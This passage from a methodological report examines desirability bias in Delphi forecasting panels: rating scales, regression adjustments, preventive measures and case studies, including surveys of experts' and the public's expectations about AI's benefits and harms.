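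The Japanese importance ratings are the closest available substitute, though not a very close one. Unrealised topics had lower importance ratings on average than realised ones, but this doesn't show how importance relates to the size of forecast errors. A panel could have dated the important topics ten years too early, and more of them could still have come true than of the others. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews the research on where biases are likely to enter foresight and describes the subject as a new field that needs further investigation.

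Some of the necessary data already exist. Beiderbeck and colleagues recorded both probability and desirability ratings for their football projections, some of which had an end date of 2022, so anyone with the original answers could now check those forecasts. One questionnaire has far too few projections for a reliable result, but researchers could pool expired projections from the many Delphi studies that collected both ratings.

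## Asking for desirability separately and adjusting the forecast

Delphi organisers can ask panelists how welcome a development would be as well as how likely it is, and use the answers to estimate what an indifferent panel would have said. The estimate can alert readers that hope may have raised a forecast, but it is least reliable when almost everyone on the panel wants the same thing, which is when decision-makers need it most. Organisers can also try to prevent the bias, although nobody has tested most of the suggested measures in a Delphi panel.

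### How to ask panelists what they want

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970, a variant with a separate scale for desirability. Turoff wanted to explore how stakeholders' positions differ, whereas earlier Delphi studies had aimed for consensus, according to Vicente Oliva's (2026) review of studies that used the variant, *The art in policy Delphi practice*. The separate scale may also help with forecasting. If a questionnaire asks only about probability, a panelist can express support for hydrogen aircraft only by giving them a high probability. A second scale lets the panelist rate them as very desirable but unlikely.

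The wording of the scale matters because analysts need to know which rating means indifference. On the football study's five-point scale, a panelist who doesn't care about a salary cap could tick 3 because it is the middle, or 1 ("very low") because they have no desire for it. Kauffeld and colleagues avoided this problem by making 0 the neutral point. A four-point scale, with no middle, would force indifferent panelists to take a side, and analysts would have to guess where the neutral point is.

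Organisers should also say what they mean by "desirable". An airline manager may think that a ban on short flights would be good for society, bad for the airline and personally inconvenient. *A look into the future of blockchain technology* (Levis, Fontana and Ughetto, 2021) defines desirability as how much an expert is in favour of a prediction coming true. This is the right definition for detecting bias, because a panelist's own wishes are what could influence the forecast. A ministry choosing policies would rather know what panelists think is good for society. Organisers who need both should ask two questions, because they can't separate the two judgements in a single answer.

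The order of the questions can influence the answers. In an experiment with baseball fans, *Not by desire alone* prompted some participants to think consistently. When the fans had stated their preference first, this prompt moved their predictions closer to it. A panelist who has just called hydrogen aircraft "very welcome" may likewise feel some pressure to call them likely. Asking about probability first avoids this pressure, but the forecast may then influence the desirability rating, as Kay and colleagues' experiments with voters and students suggest.

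A reasonable compromise is to ask for all the probabilities first and all the desirability ratings in a second pass, before panelists see any feedback. Organisers can also reverse the two passes for a random half of the panel. If desirability and probability are more closely related in one half, the question order caused the difference.

### What the extra question costs

To make their survey on blockchain quicker to complete and reduce dropouts, Levis and colleagues left out desirability. Blockchain is a technology for keeping shared records without a central authority. They invited 50 experts, of whom 35 answered the first round and 28 the second. Nobody can tell whether shortening the survey helped, because every expert received the same version.

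The omission matters more here than it would in most surveys, because Levis and colleagues recruited people who were working on blockchain projects, and most of their 20 projections described successes for the technology. Twelve of the projections ended with a median probability of 75%, including one that most transactions in the European Union, such as payments and property exchanges, would run on blockchain systems by 2030. The panel may have had good reasons for its confidence, but without desirability ratings readers cannot check whether the experts who were less keen on blockchain also thought this outcome less likely.

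Other studies have managed to ask about desirability. In 2023, the German business school WHU asked 103 experts to rate the probability, desirability and impact of 12 projections about artificial intelligence, blockchain and immersive technologies. The experts also wrote 590 text answers. The football questionnaire took longer, about 45 minutes, which Beiderbeck and colleagues considered the upper limit for their field. Of the 276 experts who opened it, 110 completed the study.

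Organisers who need to save time could cut text boxes rather than the desirability rating, which takes only one click. The football study had three text boxes for every statement, and the researchers found that the comments on impact often repeated points the experts had already made about probability. They now recommend one or two.

Organisers can also ask for desirability only once. Levis and colleagues did this with impact, which they left out of the second round because they did not expect the answers to change. Organisers could also have each panelist rate the desirability of a random third of the projections. With 15 projections and 110 panelists, each panelist would rate five and each projection would receive about 37 ratings. That is enough to estimate how desirable the panel finds each projection on average, but not to adjust every individual answer.

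### The adjustment in the football study

Ecken and colleagues proposed a procedure for identifying and measuring the bias after a survey has ended. The football researchers used it on their own data, and in a doctoral thesis Beiderbeck (2023) reports the results that their methods paper left out. The analysis had five steps:

1. The experts rated the probability and desirability of each projection on separate scales.
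2. The researchers rearranged the data so that each row held one expert's answers about one projection.
3. For each projection with a fixed end date, they calculated the correlation between desirability and probability across the experts.
4. They used this relationship to calculate adjusted probabilities.
5. They compared the adjusted and original forecasts, and checked whether the panel now agreed on any projection on which it had disagreed before.

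The table shows the seven projections with a fixed date, all for 2022. Asterisks mark correlations that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Projection | Mean probability | Interquartile range | Mean desirability (1–5) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fixed dates in the match calendar | 24% | 20 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| Investors own more of the clubs | 54% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.27* |
| Clubs employ fewer people | 41% | 30 | 1.7 | 0.16 |
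| Lower attendance at stadiums | 41% | 60 | 1.6 | 0.23* |
| One in ten lower-league clubs bankrupt | 66% | 30 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| Clubs more aware of social responsibility | 59% | 40 | 4.2 | 0.29* |
| Remote training of players widespread | 43% | 50 | 2.6 | 0.60* |

All seven correlations are positive, so the experts who wanted a development more also tended to think it more likely. But across the seven projections, average desirability and average probability are almost uncorrelated (about −0.04, compared with 0.79 in the remote-work survey). The football experts considered bankruptcies the least welcome development and also the most likely, which is understandable in the spring of 2020, when stadiums were empty. Seven projections are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that desirability and probability can be positively correlated within every projection and uncorrelated across projections.

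The adjustment changed some of the averages but did not produce agreement on any further projection. Beiderbeck relates this to the short time horizon, because Winkler and Moser hold that desirability bias is generally stronger in long-range forecasts. There is a simpler explanation. Removing a straight-line relationship with correlation *r* from a set of answers shrinks their spread by a factor of about

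√(1 − *r*²).

For remote training, a correlation of 0.60 gives a factor of 0.8, so the interquartile range would fall from 50 to about 40 points. The researchers' limit for consensus was 25 points. Even a projection with an initial range of 30 points would have needed a correlation of about 0.55 to reach that limit, and the two projections that started at 30 had correlations of 0.16 and 0.05. The adjustment was therefore very unlikely to create consensus, whatever the time horizon. Consensus is also a poor test of the adjustment, because the adjustment is meant to correct the level of a forecast.

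The other eight projections had no fixed date, so the experts chose a quarter up to the end of 2024, "later than 2024" or "never". For four of the eight, the experts who answered "never" found the development significantly less desirable than the other experts did. Among those who named a quarter, desirability was significantly related to the date for four projections, with higher desirability going with earlier dates for two and later dates for the other two. Desirability was thus more consistently related to whether experts expected a development than to when they expected it, which fits the survey for Horizon Europe, where desirability was not linked to dates.

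However, comparing dates can wrongly make hope look as if it delays forecasts. If hope leads a doubtful expert to answer "late 2024" instead of "never", it adds a hopeful person with a late date to the group that named a quarter.

### Estimating what an indifferent panel would say

The regression below is a general way to make such an adjustment, rather than Ecken and colleagues' own formula. It uses the same symbols as the earlier regression for a full panel, with *d*₀ for the neutral point:

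*p*ᵢⱼ = *c*ⱼ + *b* · (*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*₀) + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is the average probability that panelists would give to projection *j* if they were indifferent, *b* is again the number of points per step of desirability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever else made this panelist's answer differ. The adjusted probability is

*p*ᵢⱼ − *b* · (*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*₀).

To estimate *b*, analysts compare each answer with the panel's average for the same projection. Suppose three panelists rate a ban on short flights 1, 3 and 5 for desirability and give it probabilities of 28, 40 and 52%. Their desirability ratings differ from the average by −2, 0 and 2 steps, and their probabilities by −12, 0 and 12 points. Analysts multiply each panelist's two differences and add up the results, which gives 48. They divide this by the sum of the squared differences in desirability, which is 8, so *b* is 6 points per step. With many projections,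 they calculate each of the two sums across all projections before dividing.

Now suppose a panel gives hydrogen aircraft a mean probability of 68% and a mean desirability of 4.4 on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. With a slope of 6 points, the adjusted mean is

68 − 6 × (4.4 − 3) = 59.6%.

This shortcut works for means. To adjust a median or an interquartile range, analysts have to adjust every answer and then recalculate the statistic.

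The result depends heavily on the slope and the neutral point, and analysts are unsure of both. The table shows how the 68% changes under other assumptions.

| Slope (points per step) | Neutral point | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 59.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 63.8% |
| 9 | 3 | 55.4% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 56.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 47.6% |

The last row applies if panelists took "very low desirability" to mean that they did not care. This ambiguity changes the result by twelve points, more than the whole original adjustment. However, moving the neutral point raises or lowers every adjusted forecast by the same amount, so analysts who are unsure where it lies can still use the adjusted forecasts to compare projections.

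A survey can also need large adjustments even when its average desirability is close to neutral. Many of the 35 remote-work scenarios were clearly wanted or unwanted, but their ratings cancelled out to give an average of −0.04. Kauffeld and colleagues nevertheless concluded that participants had mostly rated the scenarios as rather neutral. An adjustment would hardly change the overall mean forecast, but it would lower the forecasts for the wanted scenarios and raise those for the unwanted ones.

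### Simpler methods do not correct the level

Because the full procedure took so much effort, Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend two simpler methods. One is to calculate the plain correlation between desirability and probability. This is a quick warning sign, but it does not tell readers how many points to subtract. For a single projection, the slope is

*b* = *r* · *s*ₚ / *s*_d,

where *s*ₚ and *s*_d are the standard deviations of the probability and desirability ratings. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 20 points for probability, the slope is 6 points if desirability has a standard deviation of one step and 12 points if it has a standard deviation of half a step. The same correlation can therefore go with a small or a large effect.

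The other method is to partial out desirability. Analysts predict each panelist's probability from the desirability rating and use the remainder, the part that the rating does not predict, in further analysis. For example, they could check whether the remainder is higher for panelists who expect a big impact.

Partialling out is useful for comparing panelists, but it leaves the panel's average forecast unchanged because it adjusts each forecast relative to the panel's average desirability rating. In the example, a panelist with the average rating of 4.4 would get no correction, and the mean forecast would stay at 68%. To correct for hopefulness shared by the whole panel, analysts need a neutral reference point, which neither of the simpler methods has.

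### When everyone wants the same thing

A slope estimated within projections depends entirely on panelists rating desirability differently. If they all give a projection the same rating, its slope is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. If they nearly agree, the slope can be calculated, but the projection gets hardly any weight in the overall estimate.

Suppose ten panelists rate the desirability of two projections. For the ban on short flights, their ratings are spread evenly across the five options, with two panelists at each, so the squared differences from the average add up to 20. For hydrogen aircraft, six choose 4 and four choose 5, so the squared differences add up to 2.4. The ban therefore has more than eight times as much weight in the combined slope. If the slope is 4.3 points for the ban and 20 points for the aircraft, the combined slope is about 6 points.

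This combined slope again gives 59.6% for the aircraft, while the aircraft's own slope would give 40%. Neither figure is reliable. The aircraft's own slope is based on six people who answered 60% on average and four who answered 80%. The combined slope mostly describes how people who disagree about a ban on flights answer questions about that ban. No panelist rated the aircraft's desirability below 4, so none of the forecasts came from someone indifferent to it.

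The football study's projection about bankrupt clubs is a real example. Desirability averaged 1.4, with an interquartile range of one step, and its correlation with probability was 0.05. An analyst who uses only this projection will conclude that desirability made almost no difference and leave the forecast at 66%. With 3 as the neutral point, a borrowed slope of 6 percentage points per step would raise it to about 76%. The experts' answers fit both forecasts, because almost all of them rated the bankruptcies as undesirable and the ratings varied too little to show how desirability affected probability.

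Analysts who borrow a slope also assume that wishes have the same effect on every topic. This is doubtful, since Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking in their experiments when the evidence was vaguer. A panel may be fairly realistic about an aircraft already in testing and much less so about fusion power in 2060. Analysts can estimate separate slopes for groups of similar projections, but they then have fewer answers for each slope.

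The formula also assumes that dread lowers probabilities as much as hope raises them. If the severity effect makes the most frightened panelists rate a blackout as more likely, a straight line fitted to the answers may be nearly flat even though fear influenced many of them. If a survey includes enough unwanted projections, the adjustment could use one slope for desirability ratings above the neutral point and another for ratings below it.

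### The slope can measure something other than hope

The strongest correlation in the football study could plausibly reflect knowledge rather than bias. On average, academics rated remote training 3.2 for desirability and gave it a probability of 55%, while people who worked for clubs rated it 2.3 and gave it less than 40%. Enthusiasm may have raised the academics' estimates. But club staff may also have known from experience that players could not train properly on their own, which would make the idea both less attractive and less likely. In that case, adjusting the forecast for desirability would discount their knowledge as if it were bias.

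Temperament can have a similar effect. Beiderbeck found that where the optimistic and pessimistic halves of the panel differed significantly, the optimists consistently gave higher ratings for probability, impact and desirability. A panelist who rates everything high adds to the correlation for every projection. Analysts can correct for this by including the term *a*ᵢ from the earlier regression, which accounts for each panelist's general tendency.

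Analysts should also keep the separate term *c*ⱼ for each projection, because some events are rarer than others. An analyst who pools projections without these terms could mistake an effect of rarity for an effect of desire. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, which asked participants about their own lives, answers looked most biased for marrying a millionaire and marrying a film star, although these were among the most neutral events in the set. The paper attributes the apparent bias to a statistical effect of how rare the events seemed.

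### Adjusted forecasts below 0% or above 100%

Subtracting points can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose a panelist gives a cure a probability of 4% and a desirability of 5. With a slope of 6 points and a neutral point of 3, the adjusted probability is −8%. Setting it to zero would also be wrong, because the panelist did not say that the cure was impossible.

Analysts can avoid this by making the adjustment in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A slope of 0.26 on this scale also turns the panel's 68% into 59.6% when the desirability is 4.4. But it changes the 4% for the cure to 2.4%, which is a possible probability. The method can't be applied directly to answers of exactly 0 or 100%, because these have no finite log odds. The football questionnaire offered probabilities in steps of ten points, so a panelist who meant 3% had to choose between 0 and 10%.

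### Why both figures should be published

Adjustment can make forecasts less accurate, as it did in the example of the perfectly calibrated panel. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare both the original and the adjusted forecasts with outcomes over many projections. The football analysis compared the two sets of forecasts only with each other.

Ecken and colleagues present the results of their procedure as a complement to the usual Delphi results, which seems right. Organisers should publish the original forecast, the average desirability, the slope, and the adjusted forecast with a range. For the aircraft, they could report 68% as the panel's forecast and about 60% as the estimate for an indifferent panel, with a range of 55 to 64% if the slope could plausibly be anything from 3 to 9 points. They should also state whether the slope comes from this projection or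 from others.

With both figures, readers can judge whether the adjustment matters for their decision. A ministry that will fund hydrogen airports if the probability is above 50% would fund them at either 68% or 60%. If its threshold is 65%, the two figures lead to different decisions, so it should first look for better evidence, for instance from people with no stake in aviation. If the organisers published only the adjusted figure, readers who disagreed with the neutral point could not undo the calculation.

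When almost all panelists want a development, it may be better not to give an adjusted figure. A report could instead state that 95 of 100 panelists welcomed the aircraft, so the survey can't show how much hope influenced the forecast. That would be more accurate than an adjusted figure with a decimal place.

### Preventing the bias

The football researchers used many of the preventive measures recommended in the literature. Besides printing arguments and providing separate comment boxes, they explained common biases at the start of the survey, recruited several groups of stakeholders and showed the projections in random order. Desirability and probability were still significantly correlated for four of the seven projections with a fixed date. The correlations might have been stronger without these measures, but all the experts took the same survey, so there was no comparison group.

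Winkler and Moser argue that organisers can reduce biases by adapting the design of a Delphi study. The football team drew on several sources for its preventive measures, including the review of expert biases by Bonaccorsi and colleagues. Neither work includes an estimate of how many points a particular measure would remove from a biased forecast. Organisers have to take such estimates from experiments outside Delphi studies, and those experiments cover only some of the measures.

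The best-tested step is to ask how likely something is instead of whether it will happen, which Park and colleagues studied. Most Delphi studies already do this. They could extend it to dates by replacing "When will hydrogen aircraft enter service?" with questions about the probability that they will enter service by 2035, 2040 and 2045, although nobody seems to have tested whether that reduces bias in dates.

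#### Arguments and briefing material

Printed arguments could remind panelists of evidence they would rather not think about. But the organisers who choose the arguments have wishes too, and two strong arguments for an aircraft look balanced beside two weak ones against it. Vicente Oliva warns that briefing material can become indoctrination and advises organisers to justify and document everything they give to panelists. Organisers could also ask a supporter and an opponent of the technology to write the arguments for their own sides.

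Panelists who are asked for reasons may not give evidence. The football experts wrote 3,414 comments, about 31 each. Beiderbeck classified half as beliefs and 16% as statements about cause and effect. Only 73 contained a historical analogy, and only ten contained figures. Organisers who want panelists to rely less on their hopes could, for example, ask them to name a similar technology from the past and say how long it took to enter service.

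#### Neutral wording

A projection can imply that a development is good before anyone rates it. In *Forecasting Food Innovations with a Delphi Study*, Zickafoose, Lu and Baker (2022) asked 13 experts to agree on a definition of food innovations and to forecast which ones consumers would be able to buy within five years. Ten accepted a definition under which such innovations promote human health, food security or environmental sustainability. Two pointed out that some innovations make food less healthy or harm the environment.

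Zickafoose and colleagues suggest that the word "innovation" is positive, so people may not apply it to a development that makes things worse. This leaves harmful products out of the survey, and it may encourage experts to see the rest as progress. A projection that names the product and its market share, such as "In 2027, plant-based products account for 10% of meat sales," avoids both problems.

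#### Mixed panels

Tichy's advice to mix experts with different employers works only if their wishes differ as well. The football panel included people from clubs, leagues, universities and related businesses such as broadcasters and agencies. Their wishes differed on the salary cap, which had an average desirability of 3.8 in the related businesses and 2.7 among academics. But none of the four groups wanted clubs to go bankrupt, and their average desirability ratings for bankruptcies were all between 1.3 and 1.7.

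For a projection like this, organisers would need outsiders with relevant knowledge, such as insolvency lawyers or credit analysts. They know less about football, but they can judge how long a business can last without income and have little reason to care which clubs survive. If they gave the bankruptcies a clearly higher probability than the football experts did, that would be some evidence that shared dread had lowered the football experts' estimates.

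Readers often can't tell how mixed a panel was. Vicente Oliva reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies and found that only 55 gave details of the types of expert on the panel. Only nine combined researchers, policymakers and other stakeholders. The review recommends that organisers disclose stakeholders' views, check them against other evidence, and measure panelists' confidence and optimism, which many studies neglect. None of its fourteen main recommendations is to measure desirability, although one asks organisers to make clear whether a study explores preferable futures or extrapolates from trends. The recommendations are based on published studies, and the review did not test whether they reduce bias.

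#### Scoring the forecasts

Organisers can also tell panelists that they will score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. With the Brier score, panelists do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The penalty for a moderate exaggeration is small, however. A panelist who believes 50% and answers 60% has an expected score of 0.26 instead of 0.25.

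Like a request for honesty, this incentive discourages strategic forecasting but does little to counter sincere hope. Scores can correct a sincere belief only if panelists see their results over many forecasts and draw the right conclusion, and the football fans studied by Massey and colleagues failed to draw it. Scoring also helps little with projections about 2040 unless organisers add earlier milestones, such as the certification of a hydrogen tank by 2028, and show panelists their results before the next survey.

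#### How to test preventive measures

Organisers could test most of these measures on a random half of an ordinary Delphi panel. For example, if printed arguments reduce desirability bias, the half that sees them should give lower probabilities to wanted projections and higher probabilities to unwanted ones. If the arguments only make people more doubtful, that half should give lower probabilities to both. This design also works when the whole panel shares a wish, because both halves share it equally and differ only in what they have read.

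The main obstacle is the number of panelists. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the arguments lower the forecast for a wanted projection by four points, researchers would need almost 400 people in each half of the panel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Averaging each person's answers over 15 wanted projections would reduce this to about 100 per half if the correlation between a person's answers to different projections is 0.2. The football panel of 110 would still be too small, but national surveys with thousands of respondents would be large enough.

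## Expert ratings of the benefits and harms of AI

AI researchers who view AI's possible effects more favourably also tend to think those effects more likely. Among the general public, ratings of favourability and likelihood are almost unrelated. Desirability bias would produce this pattern in people who are attached to a technology, but the researchers may also know better which useful applications are close to working. Delphi studies of AI haven't settled the question, partly because several did not ask panelists what they want.

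### The same 71 scenarios for experts and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. It used a single-round survey rather than the Delphi method. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and half had at most five years' experience with AI.

Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71. The scenarios described things AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses, dividing society or creating many jobs. On six-point scales with no neutral option, participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true. The researchers call the last rating "value", and it comes close to a desirability rating.

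Brauner and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood of 25 means somewhat above the middle, not a 25% probability. The table gives the correlations between likelihood and value, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Across people | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.54) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Across scenarios | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.48) | 0.05 (−0.18 to 0.28) |

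For the comparison across people, the researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the scenarios that person saw. The correlation of 0.39 therefore means that experts who view AI scenarios favourably in general also expect more of them to happen. It does not show that the experts who most want AI to make diagnoses are the ones who most expect it. Each expert also saw a different set of 15 scenarios, and one who happened to get pleasant, plausible scenarios would add to the correlation without being biased. A habit of giving high ratings explains little of the correlation, because the experts' likelihood and risk ratings had a correlation of only 0.14, which could be due to chance.

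The public's near-zero correlation results from two weak relationships that cancel out. People who considered the scenarios more useful thought them more likely (0.14), and so did people who considered them riskier (0.21). This pattern would follow from Vosgerau's argument that having a stake in an outcome makes it seem more likely, whether it is good or bad, but it would also follow if some people tended to choose high numbers regardless of the question.

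Across the 71 scenarios, the experts' likelihood ratings were more closely related to usefulness (0.35) than to value (0.27), and hardly related to risk (0.04). This fits unbiased forecasting fairly well, because firms build what customers find useful even when it is risky, so an unbiased expert should expect useful scenarios to come true more often. If dread were lowering the experts' estimates, they should have rated riskier scenarios as less likely. However, with so few scenarios, differences of this size are only weak evidence.

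### Experts expect more of the scenarios they like

On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25 compared with 13). The table shows where this difference comes from by splitting the scenarios according to whether the experts' average value rating was positive or negative. It uses the averages that Brauner and colleagues published for each scenario.

| Scenarios | Number | Experts' likelihood | Public's likelihood | Difference |
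|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rated them positive | 33 | 36.3 | 12.0 | 24.3 |
| Experts rated them negative | 38 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 1.5 |

Experts liked nearly all of the scenarios that they considered more likely than the public did. The public considered the scenarios experts liked about as likely as the others, which makes it harder to argue that those scenarios were simply more plausible to everyone.

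The split could exaggerate the pattern, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. If a scenario was rated by unusually enthusiastic experts, its value and likelihood ratings would both be too high. Sorting the scenarios by the public's value ratings avoids this problem, and the pattern remains. The experts' likelihood ratings were 28 points higher than the public's for the 16 scenarios that the public rated positive, and 8 points higher for the other 55.

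The experts did expect some harms. They rated misuse by criminals as both the most likely of the 71 scenarios (91) and the worst (−92). They also gave a much higher likelihood than the public did to AI favouring certain groups of people (67 compared with 13). Experts who read papers on biased algorithms have good reason to expect this, even though it is unwelcome.

Knowledge could also explain the experts' ratings of the pleasant scenarios. Experts rated the likelihood of medical diagnosis by AI at 79, compared with 47 for the public, and may have done so because they knew of systems that most people had never heard of. Some probably also chose the field because they expected it to do good, so their expectations came before their wishes. To distinguish these explanations from hope, researchers would have to check the 71 scenarios when the ten years are over.

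### Why the gap with the public does not measure bias

An American survey found an even wider gap between experts and the public. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The public sample consisted of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024.

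The difference of 39 percentage points cannot be read as a measure of the experts' wishful thinking, because experts and the public differ in their hopes, knowledge and stakes all at once. For example, an engineer who builds translation software for a living might give it an 80% chance of replacing most human translation by 2035, while a translator who could lose work to it gives it 60%. The engineer wants the software to succeed and knows how it performs in tests, while the translator fears it and knows which mistakes clients complain about. The gap between their forecasts could come from the engineer's hope, the translator's dread or what each of them knows.

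The question about impact also combines a forecast with a value judgment. Two people can agree that AI will automate most office work and still disagree about whether that is good. The survey by Brauner and colleagues is more useful for studying desirability bias because it measured likelihood and value separately.

A better comparison would use people with similar knowledge but different stakes in the outcome. For example, university AI researchers with and without shares in AI companies could read the same evidence and then judge the same projections. Shareholders may have bought their shares because they were already optimistic, so even this comparison would not completely isolate the effect of hope.

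### Delphi panels that rated both probability and desirability

AI is a common subject for Delphi studies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024, on topics including health care and manufacturing. At least two later publications report both probability and desirability ratings, and neither panel simply expected what it wanted.

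#### AI in German hospitals

*Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* (Jovy-Klein, Stead and colleagues, 2024) reports a real-time Delphi with 39 German-speaking experts on health care, AI and management. The experts rated the desirability of all 23 projections and the probability of the eight that had a fixed year, both on five-point scales. For each of the other fifteen, they chose the period in which they expected it to come true.

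Across the eight projections with a fixed year, average probability and average desirability had a correlation of about −0.35. The projection that staff shortages would lead to longer waits and inadequate care by 2027 had the highest probability rating (4.3) and the lowest desirability rating (1.3). Shortages were already evident to people working in German hospitals in 2022, which helps explain these ratings. The negative correlation doesn't rule out desirability bias, since a panel with no preference about the outcome might have rated the shortages as even more likely.

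The projections about the use of AI in treatment are harder to check. All fifteen projections without a fixed year had an average desirability above the midpoint, while four of the eight with a fixed year scored below 2. The panel therefore mostly gave dates for things it wanted and probabilities for things it didn't want, which can't be compared directly. A cluster analysis of the answers about AI found 29 "AI enthusiasts", who expected earlier adoption and a greater impact, and only seven "AI critics", so the most common date is bound to be an enthusiast's date.

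Converting ratings to percentages can also make a forecast look more confident than it is. Jovy-Klein and colleagues divided the average probability rating by five, so the 4.3 for staff shortages became 87%. By this method, a panel that unanimously answered "very low" would get 20%, and a panel averaging the midpoint of the scale would get 60%.

#### European rules for AI

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European policymakers, academics, think tank staff and a few people from industry in 2024. In the first of two rounds, up to 22 experts rated eight statements from 1 to 5 for probability and desirability.

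| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| European AI Office becomes a powerful agency | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global governance by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
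| New forms of citizen participation in the EU | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation drives innovation elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts considered the most desirable policies less probable, but this depends heavily on the statement about the pace of AI. The correlation between average probability and average desirability is about −0.41 across all eight statements and about +0.59 without that one. Eight statements are too few to show whether a panel's hopes influence its forecasts.

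Shared desirability could matter most in the last row. The experts considered it both undesirable and rather unlikely that regulation would drive innovation out of Europe. They may be right, but only two of the first-round respondents came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of experts may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They did not adjust the probabilities for desirability, and any adjustment would have been very uncertain with so few people.

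Panelists were not asked to revise their first answers in the second round, so the study can't show whether feedback would have changed them. According to Ojanen and colleagues, one forecast has held up so far, since governments have not imposed concrete safety restrictions on large models. The experts had only mild feelings about that statement, so it is weak evidence of how strong wishes affect forecasts.

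#### Other panels

A Delphi survey at the University of Turku, which covered AI among other topics, also collected both ratings. Participants thought financial pressure would probably push the university towards a market-oriented model, though many considered that undesirable.

Other AI panels answered related questions, but their answers do not allow the same check. In *Generative AI-powered social robots in education*, 16 experts ranked opportunities and challenges by importance and feasibility over one and five years. A panelist can consider an opportunity important without wanting it, or feasible without expecting anyone to pursue it. In *Advancing Toward P6 Medicine*, 30 experts scored the value and the risk of each statement about AI in internal medicine from −10 to +10.

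### Three points at which a benefit estimate can be too high

An estimate of AI's benefits depends on whether a capability arrives, how widely people adopt it and how well it works for them. Experts who hope for the benefits can overestimate all three, and these errors multiply when the estimates are combined.

Suppose a panel estimates how much of doctors' working time AI will save by drafting discharge letters in 2032. An indifferent panel and a hopeful one might answer as follows:

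| Estimate | Indifferent panel | Hopeful panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the software becomes reliable enough | 80% | 96% |
| Share of hospitals that would then use it | 50% | 60% |
| Working time it saves in those hospitals | 10% | 12% |
| Expected saving across all hospitals | 4.0% | 6.9% |

Each of the hopeful panel's estimates is 20% too high, but the expected saving is 73% too high. If a desirability adjustment corrected only the answer to the first question, the probability that the software arrives, the expected saving would fall to 5.8%, which is still 44% too high.

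The most optimistic people may differ from one estimate to the next. Developers know how well the software performs in a test, but they may overlook the work a hospital must do before using it, such as connecting it to patient records and training staff. Tichy attributed part of experts' optimism to this mistake of underestimating the difficulty of adoption. Hospital managers may foresee those problems but accept the supplier's figure for time saved, which can be too high if it leaves out the time doctors spend checking the drafts. If a letter takes 12 minutes less to write but five minutes to check, the doctor saves only seven minutes.

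Brauner and colleagues' experts distinguished between some capabilities and their benefits. They rated the likelihood that AI will promote innovation at 74, but gave only 44 for raising the standard of living and 24 for increasing the wealth of many people. In medicine the drop was smaller, from 79 for making diagnoses to 69 for improving our health. The smaller drop could reflect the experts' hopes, but AI could also improve health in ways unrelated to diagnosis.

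Panelists can't make these distinctions if a projection combines all three steps. One hospital projection in Jovy-Klein and colleagues' study covered the use of AI in administration, diagnosis and treatment, and also stated that this use would make hospitals more efficient, better, more patient-oriented and better planned. About 61% of the panelists who answered chose 2032. Some may have meant the year many hospitals would use such systems, and others the year patients would notice an improvement. *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care* took a better approach by asking researchers separately about adoption, benefits and reliability.

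Separate estimates are also easier to check. For the discharge letters, researchers could test the software on a fixed set of cases, count the hospitals that use it routinely, and compare the working time of doctors randomly assigned to use it or not. If they checked only the final figure, they could miss large mistakes. A panel that underestimates the software and overestimates adoption by the same factor will get the expected saving right, and may then trust its adoption forecasts too much next time.

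### Estimates of harm have no neutral panelists

Desirability ratings are much less helpful for studying AI's worst harms, because nobody wants those harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of risk. For each risk, the experts divided 100% across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

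The experts made one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. Without additional measures, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, it was still above 5% for every risk.

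The study does not report desirability ratings, but they would have added little, because almost everyone would have given every catastrophe the lowest rating. Dread could have lowered the estimates, and a severity effect could have raised them.

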